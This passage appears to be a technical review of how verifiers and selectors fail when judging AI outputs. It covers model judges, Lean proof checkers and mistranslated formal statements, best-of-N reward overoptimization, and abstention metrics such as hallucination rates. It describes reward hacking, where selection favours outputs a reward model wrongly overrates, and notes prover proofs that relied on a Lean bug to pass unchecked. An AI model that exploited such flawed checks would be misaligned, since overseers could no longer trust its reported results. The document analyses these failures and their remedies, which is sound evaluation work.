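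These rates are high partly because the model judges are told to require sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer, so a lucky guess counts as wrong. If users needed only the final answer, the failure rate would be much lower. With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large for that.

Problems that need more attempts tend to be those on which the generator is less accurate, but the number of attempts does not itself make an accepted answer worse. If a generator's false accept rate is 5%, it will still produce an accepted answer about once in 20 draws on a problem it can never solve. One accepted answer in 20 draws is therefore little evidence that the generator can solve the problem. Rao and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong answers rises with the number of attempts, assuming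 that the false accept rate is the same for every problem, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

The model judges' rates followed the same trend as the human experts' but were much lower. The DeepSeek judge's rate was between 42% and 53% of the human rate in each group, and the Qwen judge's was about a quarter. If the experts are right, these judges are useful for comparing easy and hard problems but not for estimating how many accepted answers are wrong. Only one expert graded each answer, so the study does not show how often the experts would have disagreed with each other.

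### Proof checkers

Computer-checked proofs come closest to a selector with no false accepts. In Lean, a widely used language for formal mathematics, people or models write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If e is zero, the formula gives 100% for any accuracy above zero, meaning that every accepted proof is valid. Even a generator that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts can then be useful, though it would need about 30,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success.

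The software around the kernel can still contain errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof command report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the usual way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, relied on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checking tool that allows only a short list of axioms and blocks some unsafe commands.

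A harder problem is that the formal statement may not match what its author meant, since the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A translation can also omit an assumption, weaken the conclusion, or, as *FaithSieve* (2026) adds, replace the claim with one that is easier to prove. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

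These errors can make a prover look better or worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems including duplicates, and confirmed 398 defects by computer. Half of these were unsafe uses of axioms in a single benchmark. After they corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

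Even if translation errors are rare, many accepted proofs can be of mistranslated statements. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 formal statements are faithful translations, and a prover solves 1% of these. The other 500 are mistranslated in ways that make them easier, and the prover solves 20% of them. It then proves 95 faithful statements and 100 unfaithful ones. More than half of its valid proofs are therefore of the wrong statement, and making more attempts would not identify them.

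*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements from research mathematics, reports a similar pattern. When its maintainers inspect proofs and disproofs found by automated provers, they mostly discover mistakes in the statements. They have fixed 291 so far. One well-known case is Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list of questions, which the AI system Aristotle solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* says it contained an unintended extra assumption, but that the proof did not use it.

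Logic solvers, which decide whether a set of formal conditions can be met, have the same weakness. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) give an example in which reversing a "greater than" sign changes the meaning of a problem but not the solver's verdict, so the verdict can't distinguish a correct translation of the problem into formal conditions from an incorrect one. They trained a language model to compare the original problem with its translation, and on a test set of 950 translations it ranked a faithful one above an unfaithful one about 96% of the time. This check is useful, but it also accepts some unfaithful translations.

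A general-purpose language model can also help people find bad statements, though it raises many false alarms. On a set of 92 problems chosen because reviewers had already labelled their errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

Another protection is to write and review the statement before anyone has a proof. In *Formal Conjectures*, other people review each contributor's statements, and contributors prove simple facts about new definitions to check that they behave as intended. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, a formal proof of the existing statement confirmed it. OpenAI used the collection's statement, with only technical changes, for its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. In both cases, the statement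 was public before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

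## When more candidates make the chosen answer worse

With a pass/fail test, making more attempts at a prompt doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Best-of-N can make the chosen output worse as N grows, because the highest-scoring candidate comes from an increasingly small fraction of outputs at the top of the score range. If the reward model overrates enough bad outputs to make up most of that fraction, drawing more candidates makes the chosen output fail more often. Researchers call this reward overoptimization or reward hacking.

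Adding candidates can make the chosen answer much worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and used the OASST reward model to pick one.

| Benchmark | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
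| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

### A flaw in the top 1% of scores

The chance that the best of N candidates comes from the top 1% of the generator's scores is 1 − 0.99^N. With 64 candidates, this is 47%. The accuracy of best-of-N therefore depends more and more on a part of the score range that a single draw almost never reaches. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this in a formula. If Q(u) is the share of correct outputs at score percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1, then

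accuracy of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

Suppose that 30% of the outputs in the lower half of the scores are correct, 80% of those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, and only 10% of those in the top 1%. The formula gives these results:

| N | 1 | 6 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 75% | 47% | 15% |

If the top 1% of outputs were as accurate as those just below them, the accuracy of a single draw would be 55.0% instead of 54.3%. A flaw that makes best-of-256 much less accurate therefore barely changes an average over all outputs. Developers usually judge reward models by such averages, for example by how often the model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

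### The 2022 study of overoptimization

The best-known early measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To see a decline clearly, the researchers needed far more graded outputs than they could pay people to label, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of outputs. They then used one of the smaller models to select outputs generated by versions of GPT-3, and the gold model to grade the selected outputs.

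They plotted the gold score against a measure of how far selection moves the outputs away from what the generator would normally produce. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and for best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence grows slowly. It is 1.4 for ten candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed the curve

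R = d × (α − β × d)

R is the gain over a single draw, and the fitted numbers α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of selection and the second is the damage, which grows faster. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the gain peaked at ten candidates, it would return to zero at about 740.

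Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws*, a later paper, points out. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

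Random errors explain part of the shortfall, because the output with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. But if the errors are Gaussian and independent of quality, a higher score still means a better output on average, so adding candidates should never lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give top scores to answers that are far too long.

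The curve is a less reliable guide to failure rates because it describes an average score, which can fall without limit, whereas accuracy cannot go below zero. The gold model also stands in for people, and because it shares its architecture with the models it grades, their errors may overlap more than a person's and a model's would. The study shows how selection diverges from the source of the training labels, but it does not measure any further gap between those labels and what people want.

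### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

For questions with a right answer, Yano and colleagues replace the gold score with the comparison described earlier, between the best-scoring correct candidate and the best-scoring wrong one. With two candidates, the result depends on whether a typical correct answer outscores a typical wrong one, but with thousands it depends on which group has the more extreme high scores. Either group can have the advantage in each case, so there are four patterns. If the scores in each group follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the means determine which group has the advantage with two candidates, and the standard deviations determine which has it with thousands.

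| Scores of correct answers, compared with wrong ones | From one candidate to two | With very many candidates | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Accuracy rises | Approaches 100% | Steady improvement |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Accuracy falls | Approaches 100% | Decline, then recovery |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Accuracy rises | Approaches 0% | Improvement, then decline |
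| Lower mean, narrower spread | Accuracy falls | Approaches 0% | Steady decline |

The third row shows reward hacking. The reward model scores correct answers higher on average, but its scores for wrong answers vary more, and occasionally a wrong answer gets a very high score.

A rough calculation shows when the wrong answers catch up. The highest of N values from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is about μ + σ√(2 log N). Let d now stand for the gap between the two means and s for the gap between the two standard deviations. The highest scores of the two groups are equal when d = s√(2 log N), so

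N = exp(d² / (2s²))

With d = 1 and s = 0.4, this gives exp(3.125), or about 23 candidates. The number rises steeply as s falls, to about 260 at s = 0.3 and about 270,000 at s = 0.2.

Yano and colleagues describe this number as a crossover scale, not the exact best N, and the two can differ widely. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Accuracy, calculated numerically without the approximation, peaks at about 67% with seven or eight candidates. It is still about 65% at 23 candidates, the number the formula gives, and returns to the 50% of a single draw only at well over 200. The formula is inaccurate because it overstates how fast the highest score grows when N is small and treats each group as if it contained all N candidates. It is best used to judge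 whether adding candidates is likely to start lowering accuracy at tens of candidates or at millions.

Whether quality declines depends more on the difference in spread than on the Gaussian shape. Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors have the same distribution for good and bad outputs, Gaussian errors never make the chosen output worse as N grows. Heavier-tailed errors, which take extreme values more often, can eventually make best-of-N no better than a single draw. If the errors are larger for bad outputs, even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N worse than a single draw.

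### What real reward-model scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested their account on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with problems from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Six highly ranked reward models scored 10,000 responses for each pair. To find the accuracy for a given N, the researchers drew N of these responses, checked whether the top-scoring one was correct, and repeated this 1,000 times.

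Correct responses had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, the wrong responses also had the wider spread, and both together are the condition for an eventual decline. Yet average accuracy over all problems kept rising, even at 8,192 candidates. The table shows two of the reward models. The "declining" rows cover the problems the paper classes as reward hacking, and the last column gives the results with a stopping rule described below.

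| Reward model | Problems | N = 32 | N = 8,192 | Up to 8,192, with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | All | 32.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| | Declining | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | All | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| | Declining | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

On some problems, adding candidates turns an occasional success into near-certain failure. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that more candidates are always better. The drop is probably exaggerated, though, because when a sample contains 8,192 of 10,000 responses, the result for one problem depends mainly on the few highest-scoring responses. Some problems may count as declining only because one of those few happened to be wrong.

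Many problems that meet the condition show no decline because the crossover is far beyond any realistic N. For the smaller Skywork model on MATH, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, the crossover calculated from the paper's average means and variances is roughly 70 candidates. With Pythia-12B, an older generator, the two groups have almost the same spread, and the crossover is too large to matter.

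The Gaussian assumption is also often wrong. On the MATH problems checked, the scores that one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model gave to Pythia-12B's wrong answers passed a test of fit to a Gaussian in only 9% of cases. Distributions that can be lopsided fitted much better. The general argument about the highest scores still holds, but the crossover formula is somewhat less reliable.

Gui and colleagues found that declines were rarer. They used public sets of 32 responses per prompt for five tasks, with various combinations of generator and reward model. Only a few combinations showed a decline, all in code generation. They also sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and GSM8K. None of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answers on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at four candidates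 and was 6.0 points lower at 256.

These results are compatible with the previous ones. Gui and colleagues looked for declines in averages over many prompts, and the averages in the other study did not decline either. A set of 32 responses also cannot show a decline that begins at 500 responses. Yu and colleagues measured a fall from 79% to 72% on GSM8K, so averages can decline, at least with a small generator and a weak enough reward model.

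### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates, but the right number differs between prompts, and a system in use has no labels showing which candidates are correct. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule uses only the scores. As candidates arrive, it fits two overlapping Gaussians to their scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. Sampling stops if the lower group has the wider spread and the estimated crossover is no larger than the number already drawn. It never stops before 32 candidates, because the approximation is poor for small samples. When sampling stops, the system returns the highest-scoring candidate so far.

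With a budget of 8,192, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the candidates for the four reward models with published figures. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for three of them and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth. On the declining problems, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points, which recovers only part of the loss. For the smaller Skywork model, accuracy on these problems was 7.9% under the rule but would have been 15.8% with a fixed limit of 32 candidates. However, that limit would have lowered accuracy over all problems by almost five points.

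The rule can also mistake the wrong answers for the correct ones. This does harm when wrong answers score higher on average but the correct answers' scores vary more, because accuracy would then have recovered with more candidates. Only 1.4% of the cases were of this kind.

### Tuning N on graded outputs

A developer who can grade a sample of outputs doesn't need to guess which group is which. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, which takes outputs that have both a reward-model score and a trusted grade, converts the scores to percentiles, and finds the N at which the expected grade stops rising.

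The method can also tune a softer form of selection, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and when λ is very large, the highest-scoring candidate is always chosen. A moderate value keeps some of the benefit of the scores without always choosing the highest-scoring candidate.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and deliberately made the scores misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft selection gave an expected reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They also ran a more realistic test, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and small reward models trained on partly incorrect labels. Tuning kept accuracy, as judged by the gold model, near its peak in cases where it would otherwise have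 collapsed. When the reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore that model.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the expected grade has at most one turning point as N grows, so the first peak is also the highest. Gui and colleagues prove only that the curve has no more turning points than the relation between score percentile and quality, and that relation could have several. For example, quality might dip between the 90th and 99th percentiles, recover above that, and fall again at the very top. Computing the whole curve is therefore safer than stopping at the first decline.

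A single N tuned on the graded sample gives the best average result across that sample's prompts, but it will be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

### Voting among repeated picks

When a reward model is unreliable, best-of-N picks its answer partly by luck, but the correct answer may still be the one it is most likely to pick. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) estimate the most likely pick without drawing more candidates. Their method forms thousands of random subsets of the N candidates, takes the highest-scoring candidate from each, and returns the final answer that wins most often. A wrong candidate that the reward model overrates can win only in the subsets that include it.

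The subsets have to be small. The program draws candidates with replacement, so a candidate can appear in a subset more than once or not at all. If each subset had N members, the top-scoring candidate would appear in 63% of the subsets and win all of those, so the method would be the same as best-of-N. With 128 candidates, one version of the method uses subsets of 11.

Rakhsha and colleagues compared the methods on five benchmarks with three generators and two reward models, and theirs beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. These are some of the results with 128 candidates:

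| Benchmark, generator and reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| MATH-500, Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 55.0% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 77.7% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

Most of the 11-point gain in the first row comes from voting itself, since an ordinary majority vote, which ignores the reward model, beat best-of-N by nine points. Across the six combinations on MATH-500, the new method beat the ordinary vote by two to five points.

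Voting makes the most likely pick more certain to win, which hurts when that pick is wrong and best-of-N would sometimes have found the right answer by chance. The method also does worse when the generator is rarely right but the reward model is accurate, because a small subset of the candidates often contains no correct one. Like any majority vote, it doesn't help choose between essays.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

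If declines come from outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, the selector can lower their scores. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The prediction tends to be poor when a response is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the response's score.

The network learned only from responses to GSM8K questions, without any labels. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy at 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response gave 22.1%. On MATH-500 too, the penalty alone did better than the combined score. The reward model was evidently lowering accuracy on those questions, and correcting its scores only partly fixed the problem.

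None of these experiments compares all the remedies on the same candidates, so a developer cannot use the reported gains to rank the remedies. The choice depends more on what the developer has available. Stopping early requires only scores, tuning requires trusted grades, and voting requires answers that a program can compare.

### Measuring the decline

An independent grader has to assess the delivered outputs, because the selector's average score for them rises with the number of candidates whether or not the outputs get better.

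Testing one value of N is not enough either. In the example with the flawed top 1%, the reward model improves on a single draw by 21 points when N is 6, but best-of-64 is seven points worse than a single draw. An evaluator who tested only N = 64 might conclude that the reward model is useless. An evaluator can grade one pool of candidates per prompt and use the best-of-N estimator given earlier to calculate the failure rate for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the value in use.

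To detect a decline in quality, the pool of candidates must be larger than the number at which the decline begins. Suppose the reward model fails only in the top 0.1% of its scores. The chosen answer comes from that range about 3% of the time with 32 candidates and about 63% of the time with 1,000. A quality curve that is still rising at 32 candidates therefore does not justify using 1,000. Gui and colleagues advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

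The average should come with results for individual prompts, or at least for types of prompt, such as code and mathematics. These results should include the share of prompts that do worse at the N in use than with a single draw, and how much worse. Curves for single prompts are noisy, so their highest point is usually higher than their final value even when there is no real decline. Gui and colleagues address the same problem in their averages by choosing a limit on N with one half of the data and measuring its effect on the other half.

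## Declining to answer: the error rate among answered questions

Two numbers describe a system that declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold:

answer rate = questions answered / all questions

error among answered = wrong answers / questions answered

Lowering the confidence threshold raises the answer rate. It usually also raises the error rate among answered questions, because the system is less confident in the additional answers. Plotting the error rate against the answer rate for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

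Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. The table shows four points on the curve for a hypothetical confidence score. The last column is for a perfect confidence score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error among answered | With a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 0% |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% | 12.5% |
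| 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

With a useless score, the system would in effect decline at random, and the error rate would be about 30% in every row. Even a perfect score cannot bring the error rate below 12.5% when the system has to answer 80 questions, because only 70 of the model's answers are correct.

The best point on the curve depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that gives 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above τ. With τ = 0.85, a wrong answer loses 5.7 times as many points as a right one gains.

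### Comparing systems at the same answer rate

Models decline to answer at very different rates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and o4-mini 1%, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Comparing two such models' error rates among answered questions would be unfair, because one attempted many questions that the other skipped.

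*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives a wrong answer to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives a right answer to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at declining the questions it would get wrong. If the second model answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, it might also get 99% of them right.

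Any single score over all questions has to give declining some value. Accuracy counts a declined question as a wrong answer, while the share of all questions answered wrongly counts it as a right one. A system can therefore lower that share by declining questions at random.

A fair comparison therefore uses the same answer rate for both systems, or uses the whole curve. The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, which is the average error rate among answered questions over all answer rates from 0 to 100%. This weights all answer rates equally, so a system with a smaller area can still make more errors at the answer rate required for a product. Computing the area also requires an adjustable threshold. A model trained to output "I don't know" for some questions has only one answer rate, and so one point on the curve, so Zhang and colleagues set the other system's threshold to match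 that rate.

At a fixed answer rate c, a system can lower its error by answering better or by choosing better which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

error among answered = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G is the net number of wrong answers that the method turns into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the earlier example with 80 questions answered, r₀ is 0.3, G is zero, and the original model would have got 14 of the 20 declined questions wrong, so D is 0.7. The formula gives an error rate of 0.375 − 0.175, or 20%.

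They applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining. The tests covered three small open-weight models and three sets of factual questions. Models trained with TruthRL had a lower error rate than the original models with a confidence threshold, but mostly because they answered better. Of the questions they declined, 84% would have been answered wrongly. The figure was only 59% for a threshold on the average log-probability of the answer, but 85% for one based on semantic entropy, described below.

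This suggested training a model only for accuracy and using a separate confidence score to decide when to decline. At TruthRL's answer rates, the best version of this approach had an average error of 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.3% to 31.5% for the better confidence scores on the original models. The small advantage over TruthRL came from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. The approach also gives more practical control over the answer rate, because the confidence threshold can be set to any value after training, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for declining moved its answer rate by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

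### Three denominators

Reports divide the number of wrong answers by three totals. In the example with 80 questions answered, the 16 wrong answers are 16% of all 100 questions, 20% of the 80 answered, and 44% of the 36 that the system did not answer correctly. The table gives the three rates for each threshold in the example.

| Questions answered | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answered questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
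|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| 80 | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 100% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions shows how often users get a wrong answer, while dividing it by answered questions shows how far they can trust an answer they receive. Dividing it by the questions that were either answered wrongly or declined shows how often the system guesses when it does not know. This last rate is 100% for a system that never declines, even if it gets 99 questions out of 100 right.

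The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the last of the three under the name "hallucination rate". Zhang and colleagues use the same name for wrong answers out of all questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the firm's test, which asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and

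hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' latest figures range from 4% to 59%. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% does not mean that it gets 59% of all questions wrong. A model with that rate that answered 60% of the questions correctly would answer 24% incorrectly, which is 59% of the remaining 40%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a published net score of 54, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Together, these figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so at most about 7%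 of its answers were wrong.

A low hallucination rate does not guarantee trustworthy answers. The next table uses results that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025 for models of that time. The last two columns are calculated from the others and do not count partly correct answers as answers.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of correct and incorrect answers |
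|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. It declined most of the questions it could not answer correctly, but it could answer so few that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Artificial Analysis therefore also counts accuracy in its overall index of model ability, and gives it twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

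Confusing the denominators can produce impossible numbers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about the firm's tests, defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A model that gets 54% of the questions right can get at most 46% wrong. The firm's own definition divides incorrect answers by the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the 88% is a share of that 46%, and the model answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

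Changes over time are also easy to misread. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November is not necessarily a step back, because it comes from a different set of questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones.

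### Confidence from repeated answers

The share of votes an answer receives can serve as its confidence score, as in the arithmetic example at the start. Counting votes is harder when the answers are sentences, because two sentences can have the same meaning but different wording.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. In its simplest form, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

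semantic entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a model answers a question about a date ten times, in ten different wordings. If seven of the answers mean 1912 and three mean 1921, the semantic entropy is 0.61, using natural logarithms. If all ten mean 1912, the entropy is zero. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 in both cases. The system declines to answer when the entropy is above a threshold.

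The method detects only errors that vary from sample to sample. If the model has learned something false and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero and the system gives the wrong answer with full confidence. Terven and colleagues also note this limit, which applies to any score based only on agreement between samples.

Later methods learn from answers graded as correct or incorrect. One such method trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the generator's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct. Once trained, the probe adds little computation. Semantic entropy needs no graded answers, but it requires several samples per question. Zhang and colleagues found the two about equally good on the original models. After the models were trained for accuracy, the probe did better on average, although semantic entropy remained the best score for one of the models on two of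 the three benchmarks.

Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every setting, but it sometimes made the model's confidence signals less informative. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 74% of TriviaQA questions, the error rate among answered questions rose from 7.1% to 9.7% with semantic entropy used to choose which questions to answer. With a probe refitted to the trained model, it fell from 8.2% to 6.0%. A developer who updates the generator therefore has to recheck the confidence score, even if the new generator is more accurate.

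Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector for Qwen3-14B on 8,000 of the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. They compared it with the original model's estimate of whether its answer was correct, after adjusting both scores on 500 further questions. On TriviaQA, using the selector instead of the model's estimate raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. Because the selector did better on both measures, the comparison doesn't require matching answer rates. Some of the remaining errors may be correct answers marked wrong, because the grader accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. On a different set of questions, the selector did worse than declining every question.

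### Turning a target into a threshold

A developer may want to promise that at most 20% of delivered answers are wrong. The obvious method is to choose the loosest threshold that meets this target on a set of labelled questions, called calibration data. This threshold may miss the target on new questions, so several methods try to add a statistical guarantee.

Let E be 1 if the answer to a question is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let S be 1 if the system delivers the answer and 0 if it declines. The quantity to control is

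error among answered = average of (E × S) / average of S

The guarantee holds on average over new questions and over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. One unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold with an error rate above the target.

A ratio is awkward to work with, but a limit on it is easy to rewrite. If the target is α, multiplying both sides by the average of S gives

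average of ((E − α) × S) ≤ 0

A running total can show whether a system meets a target error rate among the questions it answers. With a target of 20%, each wrong answer adds 0.8, each right answer subtracts 0.2, and a declined question changes nothing. The system meets the target if the total does not grow on average, which requires at least four right answers for every wrong one.

Linear expectation constraints (LEC), a method from earlier in 2026, applies this to the calibration data. It sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps a running total, and chooses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. If no threshold qualifies, the system declines every question. The margin of 1 allows for the new question, which can add at most 0.8 to the total.

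The argument for such rules starts with the loosest threshold that would be safe for the calibration data and the new question together. The new question is no different from the others, so that threshold is safe for it on average. Because of the margin, the threshold the developer uses is at least as strict. The proof would be complete if a stricter threshold could never make things worse. This holds for the number of wrong answers out of all questions, which cannot rise as the threshold becomes stricter. The running total can rise, however, because a stricter threshold may remove right answers and keep the wrong ones.

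### A counterexample and a repair

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct a case in which LEC breaks its promise. A model is right on the 10% of questions where it is most confident, wrong on the next 10%, right on the next 40% and wrong on the last 40%. The true error among answered goes up, down and up again as the threshold loosens:

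| Share of questions answered | 10% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 62.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error among answered | 0% | 50% | 20% | 16.7% | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a developer draws 25 calibration questions, with 3, 1, 15 and 6 from the four groups. After the first 19, the running total is −2.8. Two wrong answers from the last group bring it to −1.2, and a third would bring it to −0.4, so LEC accepts 21 answers, of which 3 (14%) are wrong. But on new questions, the chosen threshold would accept about 71% of answers, and 30% of those would be wrong. This loose threshold looked safe because the sample contained too few questions from the last group.

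Other samples lead to a stricter threshold, and more than half lead the system to decline everything. These do not make up for the lucky-looking samples, because a system that declines everything adds no right answers to the average. Wang and colleagues calculated the result over all possible ways the 25 questions could fall into the four groups. For a target of 20%, the error rate among answered questions is 20.8%.

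The excess is small, and the researchers found this case after examining 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. The case disproves the general guarantee but doesn't show that LEC usually fails. In tests with four Qwen models, three benchmarks and five targets, LEC's measured error exceeded the target in 21 of 60 combinations. Only four of these excesses were clear by the paper's own intervals, all on TriviaQA.

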